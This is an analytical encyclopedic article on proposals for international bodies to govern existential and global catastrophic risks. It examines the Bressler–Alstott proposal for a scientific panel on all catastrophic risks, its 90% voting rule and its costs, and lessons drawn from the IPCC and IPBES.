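# Proposals for international bodies on existential and global catastrophic risk

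## Extreme global risks and the bodies that now deal with them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, which most people might well survive. Writers on both tend to focus on nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts, giant volcanic eruptions and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Separate international institutions already deal with some of these. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear sites, the World Health Organization (WHO) declares health emergencies, and a network of observatories and space agencies watches for asteroids.

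Specialists call a direct source of harm, such as a virus or an asteroid, a hazard. Nearly every existing institution that deals with extreme global risks is a hazard-specific body, which means its mandate (the tasks and powers that states have formally given it) covers one hazard or one family of hazards. Several researchers and campaigns propose all-hazards bodies, with a mandate for extreme risks from any source.

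### How bad is catastrophic?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk", and in 2002 he applied it to outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Later authors have mostly kept both parts of this definition. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, includes irrecoverable collapse and some stranger dystopias as well as extinction. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster office and the International Science Council, define existential risk as the risk of extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide.

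"Irreversible" is the difficult word there. If civilisation collapsed and the survivors rebuilt it, Sundaram and Mani would class the collapse as a global catastrophe rather than an existential one. But Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, accept a global collapse as a lower bound for existential risk, because nobody knows how one would unfold in a world full of weapons of mass destruction. It is hard to see what evidence could settle this in advance. Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, acknowledges in *Global existential risks* (2023) that the line between catastrophic and existential risk is clearer in theory than in practice.

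Proposed numerical thresholds for global catastrophic risk vary widely. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, which funds work on these risks, proposed the loss of at least 10% of the world's population, and Rhodes and Kemp use that figure. In 2022 Luke Kemp and other colleagues raised the threshold to 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. With a little over eight billion people alive, those percentages equal roughly 800 million and roughly two billion deaths. Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh set no death threshold and instead asked whether an event exceeds the resilience of the global human system.

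Which past disasters count depends on the threshold chosen. Covid-19 killed between 7 million and perhaps 20 million people, according to Sundaram and Mani, so it may meet the lowest threshold but falls far short of the others. The 1918 influenza killed at most 100 million, or 5.4% of the people then alive. Sundaram and Mani count the Black Death as having passed 10%. They say it killed over half of the world's population, which looks like a mistake, since historians usually give figures of that order for Europe. Kemp and his colleagues chose 25% to set apart catastrophes with no historical precedent.

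A body whose mandate used the 10-million threshold could therefore have had a case in the past decade. Under the 10% threshold, it would have had none in modern times, and its staff would have to learn from scenarios and smaller disasters.

Probability estimates also depend on how severe an event must be to count. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a volcanic eruption this century at 1 in 10,000, while Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the risk of a civilisation-threatening eruption as high as 1 in 6. Sundaram and Mani present the gap as a sign that figures like Ord's can badly understate a risk, but Ord was estimating the chance that humanity never recovers, and a huge eruption need not have that result.

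### Four jobs and two legal routes

Under the proposals, a new body would do one or more of four jobs. It could assess risks by gathering existing research for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. It could coordinate existing agencies, which often work on overlapping problems. It could speak for future people, who would lose most from extinction and have no vote; supporters of an ombudsman for future generations tried and failed to get one at the UN's Rio+20 conference in 2012. Under the most ambitious proposals, it would make and enforce rules, which requires verification, meaning inspection or monitoring to check that states keep their commitments.

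Sundaram and Mani cite a 2023 literature review in which Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos sorted proposals for international AI institutions into seven models. These include joint research, emergency response and the distribution of benefits, which are not among the four jobs.

How much a body can do depends a good deal on how states create it. The UN General Assembly can create one, known in law as a subsidiary organ, by passing a resolution. Each member state has one vote, and none has a veto. This process is relatively quick because no parliament has to ratify anything, and the new body belongs to all UN members from the start. However, the Assembly cannot give the body powers that the Assembly itself lacks. It can direct the UN's staff and budget, but it can only make recommendations to governments. A later Assembly can also shrink or abolish the body.

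The UN General Assembly founded the UN Environment Programme in 1972. The programme's job includes coordinating the UN's environmental agreements, in a field with about 1,300 multilateral agreements. Rhodes and Kemp say it is short of resources and has often struggled with this task.

The other way to create an international body is by treaty. States negotiate a text, and those that ratify it accept legal duties and can set up an agency to oversee them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is one such agency. When Rhodes and Kemp wrote, it had about 500 staff and a budget of around €70 million a year, and it ran inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A General Assembly resolution could not have given its inspectors a right of entry. However, a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the states that matter most can stay out.

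A treaty does not guarantee a strong agency either. Rhodes and Kemp found that the Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people and no verification system. Talks on creating one had failed in the early 2000s. The Convention on Biological Diversity has limited power over large-scale geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Its members adopted something close to a moratorium in 2010, but the decision was non-binding, and the United States, one of the countries most likely to develop the technology, is not a member.

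Assessment, coordination and advocacy for future people do not need a treaty, but binding rules normally do. The UN Security Council is the partial exception because it can impose duties on every member state, as it did in 2004 with Resolution 1540, on keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Any of the Council's five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, can veto such a decision.

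### The map that Rhodes and Kemp drew

Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp give the fullest account of which of these jobs anyone does now. They wrote their survey for the Global Challenges Foundation in 2019, when both were at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and it came out again as a book chapter in 2024.

They started from the foundation's 2018 list of risks and, after talking to colleagues, adjusted it to eight hazards. For each one they mapped what political scientists call a regime complex, meaning all the institutions that address the same international problem. They included expert networks, campaign groups and companies as well as treaties and UN agencies, because for some hazards these groups are the main ones dealing with the problem. They recorded what the arrangements cover, where the gaps are and what needs attention. The table summarizes their findings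 as of 2019.

| Hazard | What existed | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| AI (cyberwarfare, human-level AI, autonomous weapons) | Voluntary principles, company self-regulation, unproductive talks on autonomous weapons | No international law on human-level AI; almost none on cyberwarfare |
| Asteroid impact | UN outer space committee, warning network, mission-planning group | Preparing for an impact and recovering from one |
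| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | WHO and its health regulations, two weapons conventions, animal health and food agencies | No verification for biological weapons; weak national capacity to contain outbreaks |
| Climate change | UN framework convention, Paris Agreement, scientific panel, climate funds | Tipping points, extreme warming, fossil fuel supply; weak compliance |
| Solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) | Non-binding biodiversity decisions, a 1976 ban on hostile uses | Almost no binding rules for research or deployment |
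| Unknown risks | Scattered foresight exercises, disease surveillance | No established system for spotting them |
| Nuclear war | Non-proliferation treaty, inspections, test monitoring, arms control agreements | Little prospect of disarmament; very little planning for the aftermath |
| Super-volcanic eruption | Observatories and expert networks | No global organisation with a mandate; no standard alert levels |

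The effort put into each risk does not closely match the danger it poses. Rhodes and Kemp give a frequency of about one super-eruption every 17,000 years, against one globally catastrophic asteroid impact every several hundred thousand years, yet the arrangements for asteroids are much better than those for eruptions. This may be partly because engineers can hope to deflect an asteroid, while nobody knows how to stop an eruption. Preparing for the consequences is therefore more important for volcanoes, but preparation is the weakest part of the arrangements.

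Three rows of the table show the same gap. A large asteroid impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war could each darken the sky, cool the planet and ruin harvests. Rhodes and Kemp found that in all three cases the response would fall to general disaster agencies, which plan for smaller events. This is probably the best evidence in the survey for work that covers several hazards together, whichever body does it.

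By contrast, plenty of institutions deal with climate change, but they concentrate on average outcomes and have no dedicated way to react quickly if a tipping point approaches. Rhodes and Kemp wanted research on what they call tail risk treaties, in which states would agree beforehand to step up action sharply once early warning signs of a catastrophic change appear.

They also examined two "drivers" that could make any hazard worse, inequality and ecological collapse, and found the coverage of both patchy or ineffective. The case for including inequality rests largely on studies of how past civilisations fell and is more open to dispute than the case for including viruses or warheads.

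All of this is expert judgement, and other researchers might well grade some gaps differently. Rhodes and Kemp call their maps representative rather than exhaustive, and they could not assess how far intelligence agencies share warnings with each other. It is easier to check their main conclusion that in 2019 no central body had the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them.

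Rhodes and Kemp recommended milder steps than creating such a body: tail risk treaties, policies that address several risks at once, research on how hazards and drivers interact, and better foresight at the UN. They thought a coordination body for the whole UN system "could be a useful resource" if action against one risk turned out to aggravate another. They also pointed out that existing bodies are short of money, that poorer states already struggle to attend every forum, and that each additional set of rules raises the odds of contradiction. These complaints about fragmentation are reasons not to simply add another body, but they also support creating one that would replace or organise some of the existing ones.

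### What has changed since 2019

Several rows of the table are out of date. WHO members finished negotiating the text of a pandemic agreement in April 2025, after more than three years. Nuclear arms control has weakened, because New START, which Sundaram and Mani counted as the only US–Russian arms treaty left, expired in February 2026. Two UN publications have narrowed the gap in foresight, though neither gives anyone authority to act on a warning. The UN's disaster office (UNDRR), which Rhodes and Kemp had criticised for focusing on ordinary natural hazards, has since published *Hazards with escalation potential*, a study of how hazards could grow into global or existential catastrophes. The *UN Global Risk Report*, which uses data from 2024, covers AI, biological risks, a new pandemic and large natural hazards in a single survey.

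The AI row is the most out of date. In 2019 Rhodes and Kemp could describe the development of human-level AI as ungoverned. The main UN activities they mentioned were an annual summit on beneficial uses and a plan to draft a common strategy for UN agencies. Klare (2025) reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that by late September 2025 both the Security Council and the General Assembly were holding meetings on AI, where senior officials and company representatives said the technology needed more international scrutiny.

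That is a large change from the UN that Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson described in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (2020). They searched the UN Digital Library for discussion of existential risks and found 97 mentions, of which 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. Other existential risks, and existential risk as a category, hardly appeared. Boyd and Wilson took this as a sign of inadequate attention and urged member states to press for UN action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and super-eruptions, along the lines of existing efforts on nuclear war and asteroids.

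The count is suggestive but limited evidence, because it measures how diplomats and officials talk, and a UN committee can do useful work on asteroids without calling them existential. Still, 97 mentions is very few for so large a library. Boyd and Wilson also describe protection against these risks as a global public good, a benefit that reaches every country whether or not it paid, which gives each government a reason to let others pay.

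In 2019, the legal scholar Reinmar Nindler published an article on the UN's ability to manage existential risks, with AI as its main case. Rhodes and Kemp place it among a handful of earlier studies that looked at broad structures and scenarios but did not review the hazards systematically.

In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). He called on the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chain, to agree on red lines for what the technology must never do.

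## A proposed scientific panel on all global catastrophic risks

Assessing risks is probably the easiest job for governments to hand to a new body, because a body that only reviews research cannot order anyone to do anything. The most detailed design for such a body appears in *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)* (Bressler and Alstott, 2023), a paper in the proceedings of a Stanford conference on existential risk. It proposes a panel of experts that would assess existing research for governments and do none of its own. Danny Bressler, an economist, and Jeff Alstott, who works at the American research organisation RAND, borrowed much of the panel's structure from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and changed some of the parts that make the IPCC slow.

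### What the panel would cover

Bressler and Alstott define a global catastrophic risk as one that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation worldwide. By their figures, the Black Death killed about 13% of the world's population, which passes the 10% threshold that Rhodes and Kemp use. But the Black Death doesn't meet Bressler and Alstott's definition, because civilisation survived. The Second World War, the 1918 influenza and the fall of Rome don't meet it either. They think the only past event that might qualify is the eruption of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Some studies suggest that only a few thousand people survived it, although other researchers doubt this.

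A risk must also be able to cause the catastrophe directly. Poverty, inequality, education and health would therefore not get their own reports, though a report could discuss them as sources of instability. Rhodes and Kemp, by contrast, treated inequality separately in their survey. Leaving it out keeps the mandate manageable but may make the panel less attractive to poorer countries, whose votes it would need.

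Bressler and Alstott suggest two working groups as an example, but leave the choice to the panel's members. One would cover "object-level" risks, meaning specific hazards: nuclear weapons, pandemics, AI, climate change, biodiversity loss, asteroids, super-volcanoes and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The other would cover "meta-level" topics that matter for every hazard, such as forecasting methods, how failures spread through complex systems, the psychology of risk, international cooperation and the search for unknown risks.

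The panel's climate report would omit most of what the IPCC covers. It would assess whether climate change could by itself cause civilisation to collapse, and whether it would make other catastrophes more likely or more severe.

### Who would run it

Each participating country would appoint one delegate, who would represent it politically and technically. The delegates would form a Delegates Assembly, which would elect the leadership, approve topics and endorse reports. It would hold a large meeting in person every five years and a shorter one every year, and vote remotely in between.

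The Assembly would elect an executive board of a chair and three vice-chairs, and a five-member board for each working group. At least one vice-chair must come from a developing economy and at least one from a developed economy. Each working group's board must have at least two members from each type of economy. The boards must also mix disciplines, so that no single field, such as physics or economics, takes all the seats.

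Task forces of volunteers from universities, industry and government would write the reports. Each working group would have five to ten full-time staff to help them, funded by the developed countries with seats on the group's board. A separate review team would choose the referees. This team would be only partly independent, because the executive board, which would also decide on content, would appoint the chief review editor.

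### One report, from topic vote to publication

Suppose the board of the object-level group wants a report on super-volcanoes. It puts the topic to the delegates, who have one month to vote yes or no. The topic needs approval from 90% of the delegates who vote by the deadline.

The board then picks two team leads, one from a developed and one from a developing economy. One must be a natural scientist or technical expert and the other a social scientist. The leads recruit the remaining authors, and the task force spends about a year drafting the findings, with funding for two to four in-person meetings. Every hazard report follows the same outline, covering the science of the risk, its likely impacts, its timing and probability, and the options for preventing or mitigating it. The common outline should let readers compare risks such as volcanoes and pandemics.

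The chief review editor appoints a review monitor, who sends the draft to outside experts. The report's authors see the comments without names and have to respond to them, and the monitor settles disputes. Bressler and Alstott expect the review to take several months. The panel publishes the unsigned comments and a list of the reviewers with the report.

The second draft comes with a technical summary and a summary for policymakers. Only the summary for policymakers contains recommendations. Any author can suggest them, including untried measures, and the team leads decide which to include. Experts then check the new material while delegates have two months to comment. Delegates also vote yes or no on each recommendation, and the task force receives the tally. If only 68% of delegates approve a recommendation, for example, the authors should probably rewrite or drop it.

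After the final changes, the delegates vote to endorse the main findings as a whole, the technical summary section by section, and the summary for policymakers line by line. Each vote needs 90% to pass. Bressler and Alstott give no deadline for this step. If the second draft takes a few months, the whole process would last close to two years.

Three years into each five-year cycle, the working group boards begin condensing their reports into one summary per group. Delegates again have two months to comment. They vote on the summaries line by line at the fourth annual meeting, and any line with less than 90% support is removed.

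### Reporting disagreement

The IPCC uses its "best endeavours to achieve consensus," its chair, Jim Skea, said in a March 2026 press release that appears in EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok*. Bressler and Alstott want their panel to report where experts agree, where they disagree and how uncertain each finding is. They also want it to cover "long tail" possibilities, which fall outside the range most experts expect but still deserve a government's attention.

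The panel would have to handle figures such as Ord's 1 in 10,000 for volcanoes and Cassidy and Mani's 1 in 6. A committee that needs consensus might settle on a vague phrase or leave the numbers out. Under this design, the panel's authors would print both figures, explain that they measure different outcomes, and say how much of the gap remains after accounting for that difference.

The report then goes to governments, and this part of the design is less convincing. Delegates vote on the findings only as a fair account of current knowledge, so they can endorse the sentence "experts disagree about this" without taking a side. Recommendations are harder, because a delegate who votes for one has accepted it, at least on paper. The IPCC mostly avoids this difficulty. According to *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport,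 2025), its reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing any.

Bressler partly conceded the problem in an online discussion of the proposal, guessing that the panel's findings would be more cautious than a single country's, as the IPCC's are compared with those of the US National Climate Assessment. Bressler thought the findings would still be useful as a guide to policies most governments could accept. That seems right, but such a guide would be a poor source of warnings about unlikely but extreme outcomes.

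Some of the caution may enter the text before any delegate sees it. Modern Diplomacy's *IPCC’s Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk* (2024) notes that thousands of studies refer to catastrophic risk or climate catastrophe, and argues that IPCC authors filter this language out, even though many of them are deeply alarmed. If so, changing the voting rule would not prevent this filtering.

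### What the 90% rule does

Bressler and Alstott claim that the panel would be nimble, partly because recommendations would need support from only 90% of delegates. The number of objectors needed to block a line depends on how many delegates vote.

| Delegates voting | Yes votes needed | No votes that block |
|---|---|---|
| 193 (every UN member) | 174 | 20 |
| 89 | 81 | 9 |
| 60 | 54 | 7 |
| 40 | 36 | 5 |

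A turnout of 89 is realistic, since Templeton and colleagues counted representatives of 89 of the IPCC's 195 member countries at its session in Lima in October 2025. If 89 delegates voted, the nine nuclear-armed states together would have exactly enough votes to block a line about disarmament, which they could not do if 193 voted.

These numbers depend on not counting absent delegates, a rule that Bressler and Alstott state only for the vote on topics. If absence counted as a "no" in the final vote, a turnout of 89 could not produce the 174 endorsements needed, and the panel could not publish anything.

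They also say that scientific findings face a lower bar than recommendations. Both require the same percentage of votes, but delegates vote on the findings all at once, so a group of 20 that dislikes one sentence would have to reject all the findings to remove it. In the summary for policymakers, the same group could strike out that sentence alone. Different groups could strike out different sentences, leaving only those that no group of 20 governments objected to.

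The topic vote may be the more serious weakness, because 20 delegates could prevent a report from being written. NATO has 32 members, enough to block a report on nuclear weapons.

Still, 90% is a large improvement on consensus. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on when the IPCC should publish its next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among the countries that resisted a faster schedule. Five countries could block a 90% vote only if fewer than 50 took part. Others may have sided with them, so a vote might also have failed, but it would have produced a result.

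The proposed panel would tally votes on every recommendation, but it is less clear that governments would agree to be counted. Templeton and colleagues report that in Lima, Saudi Arabia refused to approve the minutes of an earlier IPCC meeting because they contained words indicating "general support", and that it also objected to naming countries in such minutes.

### Is it nimble?

The panel could publish each report when it was ready, and delegates could vote from home. The IPCC, by comparison, finished its last two full assessments in 2014 and 2023, with shorter special reports in between.

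Two years is a reasonable time for a report on volcanoes, but a report on AI that took as long would describe systems that their developers had already replaced. Bressler and Alstott describe no faster procedure for a threat that appears suddenly.

Delegates would also have a heavy workload. The two illustrative working groups cover 16 possible topics. If each summary for policymakers had 100 lines, delegates would vote on 1,600 lines in a cycle, on top of their work on drafts, recommendations and the five-year summaries. Rhodes and Kemp found that poorer states already struggle to attend every forum. Many delegates would probably miss deadlines. The process would continue without them, but countries with enough staff to take part would have more power to block decisions.

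According to Basu, countries that resisted the faster IPCC schedule argued that more time would ease the burden of reviews and allow wider participation. They would presumably object to a two-month limit on comments for the same reasons. The proposed panel would be quicker than the IPCC, but calling it "nimble" overstates its speed.

### Creating it and paying for it

Bressler and Alstott propose that the UN General Assembly create the panel by resolution, as a subsidiary organ. They consider this achievable because the Assembly passes most resolutions without a vote, including the one that endorsed the IPCC in 1988.

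The IPCC is not an exact precedent, because it was founded by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, not by the Assembly. Both still support it, and the new panel would have no such sponsors. But the proposal could win enough votes in the Assembly, which requires at most a two-thirds majority, or 129 votes if all 193 members take part. Creating the panel would therefore take less agreement than approving a contested line in one of its summaries.

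They also argue that the panel would be cheap, comparing it with the IPCC, whose annual budget they give as roughly $4.5 million. That figure comes from a 2016 document and is well out of date. The IPCC's *Trust Fund Programme and Budget* (2025) lists a revised budget of 10.4 million Swiss francs for 2025 and a proposed budget of 12.1 million (about $15 million at the exchange rate of the time) for 2026. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* gives a lower figure of about $9 million a year. The gap may be because the IPCC tends to spend less than it budgets. Halfway through 2025, it had spent only 2.9 million francs.

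Even the larger figure leaves out much of the support the IPCC receives. The World Meteorological Organization pays its secretary, and the UN Environment Programme pays the deputy secretary. Individual governments support the technical staff and host meetings, and the scientists work unpaid.

At the IPCC's rates, the new panel would cost roughly 5 million francs a year, not counting the working group staff. The IPCC budgets 4,000 francs per journey, plus 17% for meeting costs. If 16 task forces had 20 authors each and met three times, their meetings would cost about 4.5 million francs over five years, or 0.9 million a year. An annual four-day assembly would add about 0.8 million, and a secretariat the size of the IPCC's another 3.2 million. Bressler and Alstott used an old number, but they were right that the panel would cost governments very little.

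The IPCC is cheap to run but still has funding problems, because it depends on voluntary contributions. Its trust fund has shrunk by roughly 30% in recent years, partly because the United States stopped paying, according to Inside Climate News. In June 2026, an IPCC representative said that only 19% of that year's approved budget had arrived, the Pacific news service PINA reported.

The October meeting in Addis Ababa also ended without a budget. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed on one for 2027 only on 4 December and postponed the argument about the schedule until March. Robert Vautard, co-chair of an IPCC working group, said that its work could continue, but "under very difficult conditions". A new panel without the IPCC's reputation could face the same problems much sooner.

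### Would it polarise the subject?

When Bressler posted the proposal online, one reader objected that copying the IPCC could make extreme risks as politically divisive as climate change. The reader argued that the IPCC gained its standing when governments were keen to cooperate on the environment, and that even then it didn't change the course of climate action much. Geopolitical rivalry and populist hostility to international institutions have grown since then, so an appeal to the world's experts might now put off many of the voters whose support is needed. The reader preferred efforts led by individual countries.

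Bressler also supported national efforts and saw them as compatible with an international panel. The United States has produced its own climate assessment alongside the IPCC's, often with the same people, and an international panel might encourage more countries to do the same. Bressler doubted that the IPCC had contributed to polarisation. If anything, it had established some basic facts so firmly that opponents of climate policy often make a point of accepting them and argue about costs and free-riding instead.

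The reader replied that this missed the point, which was what the IPCC represents, regardless of what it had done. The reader thought it would be a mistake to make a risk look like climate change while its politics are still taking shape, especially if reducing the risk requires broad support for something as difficult as constraining AI progress.

Bressler answered that the IPCC had suffered from polarisation but had not caused it, and that climate politics would have been just as bitter without the panel. The similar panel on biodiversity was set up in 2012, when politics was more polarised, and Bressler knew of no credible accusation that it had divided anyone. The reader did not accept the comparison, saying that almost nobody in the United States treats biodiversity as a national political issue, so there was nothing to polarise.

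The United States has since withdrawn from the IPCC, which has put the panel's budget under heavy pressure, according to Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026). This helps the reader's case a little because it shows that such a panel can become a target, though Bressler never denied that. It does not show that the IPCC made anyone more hostile to climate policy, and it is hard to think of evidence that would settle whether it did. The worry seems strongest for AI, where large companies and national rivalries are involved, and weakest for asteroids and volcanoes, where hardly anyone stands to lose from a report.

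### Uptake and rival designs

In the same discussion, Bressler knew of nobody working to set up the panel, and there is no sign that this has changed. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have proposed the panel to the General Assembly, although governments have created expert panels on single threats.

Several alternatives would avoid the need for a new all-hazards panel. One is a national assessment, such as RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) in the United States, which officials at the Department of Homeland Security advised on. A country can carry out such a study without other governments' approval, but those governments have less reason to trust it, particularly on nuclear weapons or AI.

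Researchers could also do the work themselves. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) proposed combining research on the different risks in a single analysis of the kind that often informs public policy. Researchers working this way could publish whatever they concluded, but no government would have committed to reading it. Sundaram and Mani's review for UNDRR and the International Science Council falls between independent research and an intergovernmental panel. It has an official audience and doesn't need line-by-line approval, but it has no permanent staff or regular cycle.

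Another option is to use the IPCC. The Columbian reported that in 2022 Luke Kemp and ten other scientists asked it for a special report on catastrophic climate change, including the possibility of societal collapse or human extinction. Such a report would need no new institution, but it would cover only one hazard and go through the approval process that critics blame for the IPCC's caution.

The Global Challenges Foundation wanted a much stronger international body. In a report on 12 global risks, it said that the greatest threats to humanity appear insurmountable without an international body that has a mandate to make decisions, which a scientific panel would not have. One of the 12 risks is bad global governance in the future, which a panel would struggle to get permission to study if 90% of governments had to approve its topics.

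## The climate and biodiversity panels as models

The IPCC is older than the climate treaty it informs. Its two founding agencies set it up in 1988 through a memorandum of understanding, and the General Assembly asked it to review the science of climate change, the likely impacts and the possible responses, including what a future climate convention might contain. Governments used its first assessment, published in 1990, as the basis for negotiating that convention, which they adopted in 1992. They also moved the drafting of policy options from the panel to the negotiating committee, so the IPCC now supplies evidence for policies that others draft.

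Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) recount this history in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, a paper for the designers of a new panel on antimicrobial resistance. Hannah Hughes, a political scientist at Aberystwyth University, has studied the IPCC since 2008. The paper also draws on interviews and round tables with 14 people who had worked in the IPCC or researched it.

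### How the IPCC writes a report

Governments decide to produce a report, elect a bureau of about 40 experts to lead the work, and approve the outline. Governments, observer organisations and the bureau then nominate authors, and the co-chairs of each working group choose from the nominees. Two scientists lead each chapter, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The authors, who are unpaid, review the published research and send their drafts to outside experts and governments for comment.

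Only the summary for policymakers goes through line-by-line approval. Delegates and authors meet for about five days, and delegates can object that a sentence is unclear, overstates its certainty or tells governments what to do. Decisions need consensus. A government that disagrees can have its view recorded, but in practice the authors have to accommodate every strongly held objection that a delegate raises.

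Roughly 120 of the 195 member governments attend these meetings, and only about 40 take an active part, according to Hughes and colleagues. Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia are among the most active. When a session overruns, delegates from poorer countries who travel on the IPCC's trust fund sometimes have to leave before the end and may miss the final bargaining.

Lobbyists used to take part as well. At the 1995 approval session for the second assessment, the Global Climate Coalition, a US-based industry group, appeared to be working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations to slow the meeting. The IPCC then restricted outside groups' right to intervene.

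### How the biodiversity platform differs

The other large panel of this type is the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012. *Pathways to an Intergovernmental Panel on Pandemics* (Carlson, Trisos and colleagues, 2025) compares the two.

| | IPCC | IPBES |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Two UN agencies | A group of governments |
| Legal status | UN body | Outside the UN, with secretariat support from the UN Environment Programme |
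| Main output | A full assessment every five to eight years, plus special reports | By mid-2025, one global assessment, four regional ones and seven on particular topics or methods |
| Approval of summaries | Line by line | Line by line |
| Funding | Voluntary, from governments and international organisations | The same, plus philanthropy and companies |

IPBES puts more of its effort into narrow reports, which take about three years, as do the IPCC's special reports. Both panels also publish workshop reports, which are much quicker because they cover less ground and have a lighter review. Governments do not approve or endorse the synopses of workshop reports, and these reports tend to attract less attention.

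Governments have refused to let either panel recommend a specific action to a specific government, which is the kind of recommendation Bressler and Alstott want.

### What approval changes, and what it costs

Hughes and colleagues report that government negotiation has led to parts of IPCC summaries being reworded and removed, and accounts of the bargaining have reached the press. The researchers don't say how many changes were made or whether most of them weakened or strengthened the scientific findings. Critics usually assume that delegates weaken them.

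The best recent evidence, however, suggests that the IPCC's summaries for policymakers lean towards the severe end of its technical evidence. In a 2026 study quoted by The Spectator Australia, Galiani and colleagues used language models to compare these summaries with the IPCC's technical summaries. They found that the policymaker summaries stayed within the accepted scientific ranges. Most of the shift came from emphasising larger impacts within those ranges, and almost none from choosing worst-case emissions scenarios. Pielke argues in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that the summaries amplified extreme projections and dropped the context.

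The comparison covers both the scientists' drafting and the delegates' later editing, so it doesn't show that delegates push summaries towards alarm. It also doesn't establish how the IPCC treats catastrophe. A summary can favour the upper half of a range and still leave out everything beyond it, including the outcomes a panel on extreme risks would have to examine.

The case for approval is that it gives governments a stake in the result. Officials who comment on drafts learn the subject, and a government that has accepted a sentence finds it harder to dispute later. The Paris Agreement also made IPCC reports a formal input to the global stocktake, a review of collective progress that governments hold every five years. Carlson and colleagues add that both panels have issued bolder warnings over time without any measurable loss of public confidence.

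Some of the people Hughes and colleagues consulted thought governments would feel this ownership even if they only approved the outline and reviewed the drafts, leaving the authors to decide the final recommendations. That would remove the slowest and most political step, but it is unclear whether governments would take the result as seriously.

Approval sessions take days, but the IPCC has lost far more time to its need for consensus on everything else. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026) reports that the dispute over when to publish the seventh assessment has lasted nearly three years. The dispute is about whether the three main reports should be ready for the next stocktake, which ends in late 2028.

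*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables still under discussion. Two would deliver all three reports by October 2028, and the other two would run into 2029. Even under the fastest, only the physical science report would come out before the stocktake's technical phase closes in June 2028. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, told Carbon Brief in April that all three could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026. The postponement to March means governments will miss that deadline.

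The delay is partly due to the panel's authority. Governments fight over the date because the reports feed into a negotiation.

### Uptake, and the countries that struggle to take part

Hughes and colleagues draw two main lessons: the people who have to act on a report should help to shape it, and poorer countries need more than an invitation to participate. The IPCC's first chair, Bert Bolin, argued that many countries would not trust an assessment if their own scientists and officials had played no part in it.

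The IPCC pays for travel and reserves places for authors from developing countries, but developed countries still participate more. Every government has a "focal point", an official who handles its dealings with the panel. For the fourth assessment, over 90% of focal points in developed countries nominated authors, against about half of those in developing countries. The staff who support each working group have mostly been based at the institution of the co-chair from a developed country, and that institution's ideas and contacts have tended to dominate the report.

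Some authors also lack access to journals. When meetings went online during Covid-19, poor internet connections cut some off entirely. Others drop out because they have no research assistant or paid time, yet their names stay on the chapter, so the author lists overstate how widely the work was shared. The IPCC has responded with a larger bureau and briefings for delegates, and the sixth assessment had the panel's most diverse group of authors so far.

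If a panel on all extreme risks required every team to have a leader from a developing economy, it would therefore also need to make sure those leaders had staff.

Getting governments to use an all-hazards panel's reports would be even harder. Most IPCC focal points work in environment departments or weather offices, which suits climate reports. A report on nuclear war would concern the defence ministry and one on pandemics the health ministry, so no single official could easily handle both. The IPCC also serves a treaty process that relies on its findings, while an all-hazards panel would have no such process unless governments created one.

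### Does the IPCC neglect the worst cases?

The main evidence that it does comes from *Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021), which counted every mention of a temperature in degrees Celsius in the fifth assessment's working group reports and the special reports published up to 2020. The paper compared these counts with a published estimate of how likely each level of warming would be if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million (ppm), which many scenarios without strong climate policy pass by 2100.

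| Warming | Probability at 700 ppm | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C or more | About two-thirds | Just over 10% |
| 6 °C or more | 10% | Under 1% |

More than half of the mentions were of 1.5 °C. High temperatures may get even less coverage than the table suggests, because many mentions of them had nothing to do with global warming. For example, one of the three mentions of 8 °C in one report was about the temperature that suits salmon.

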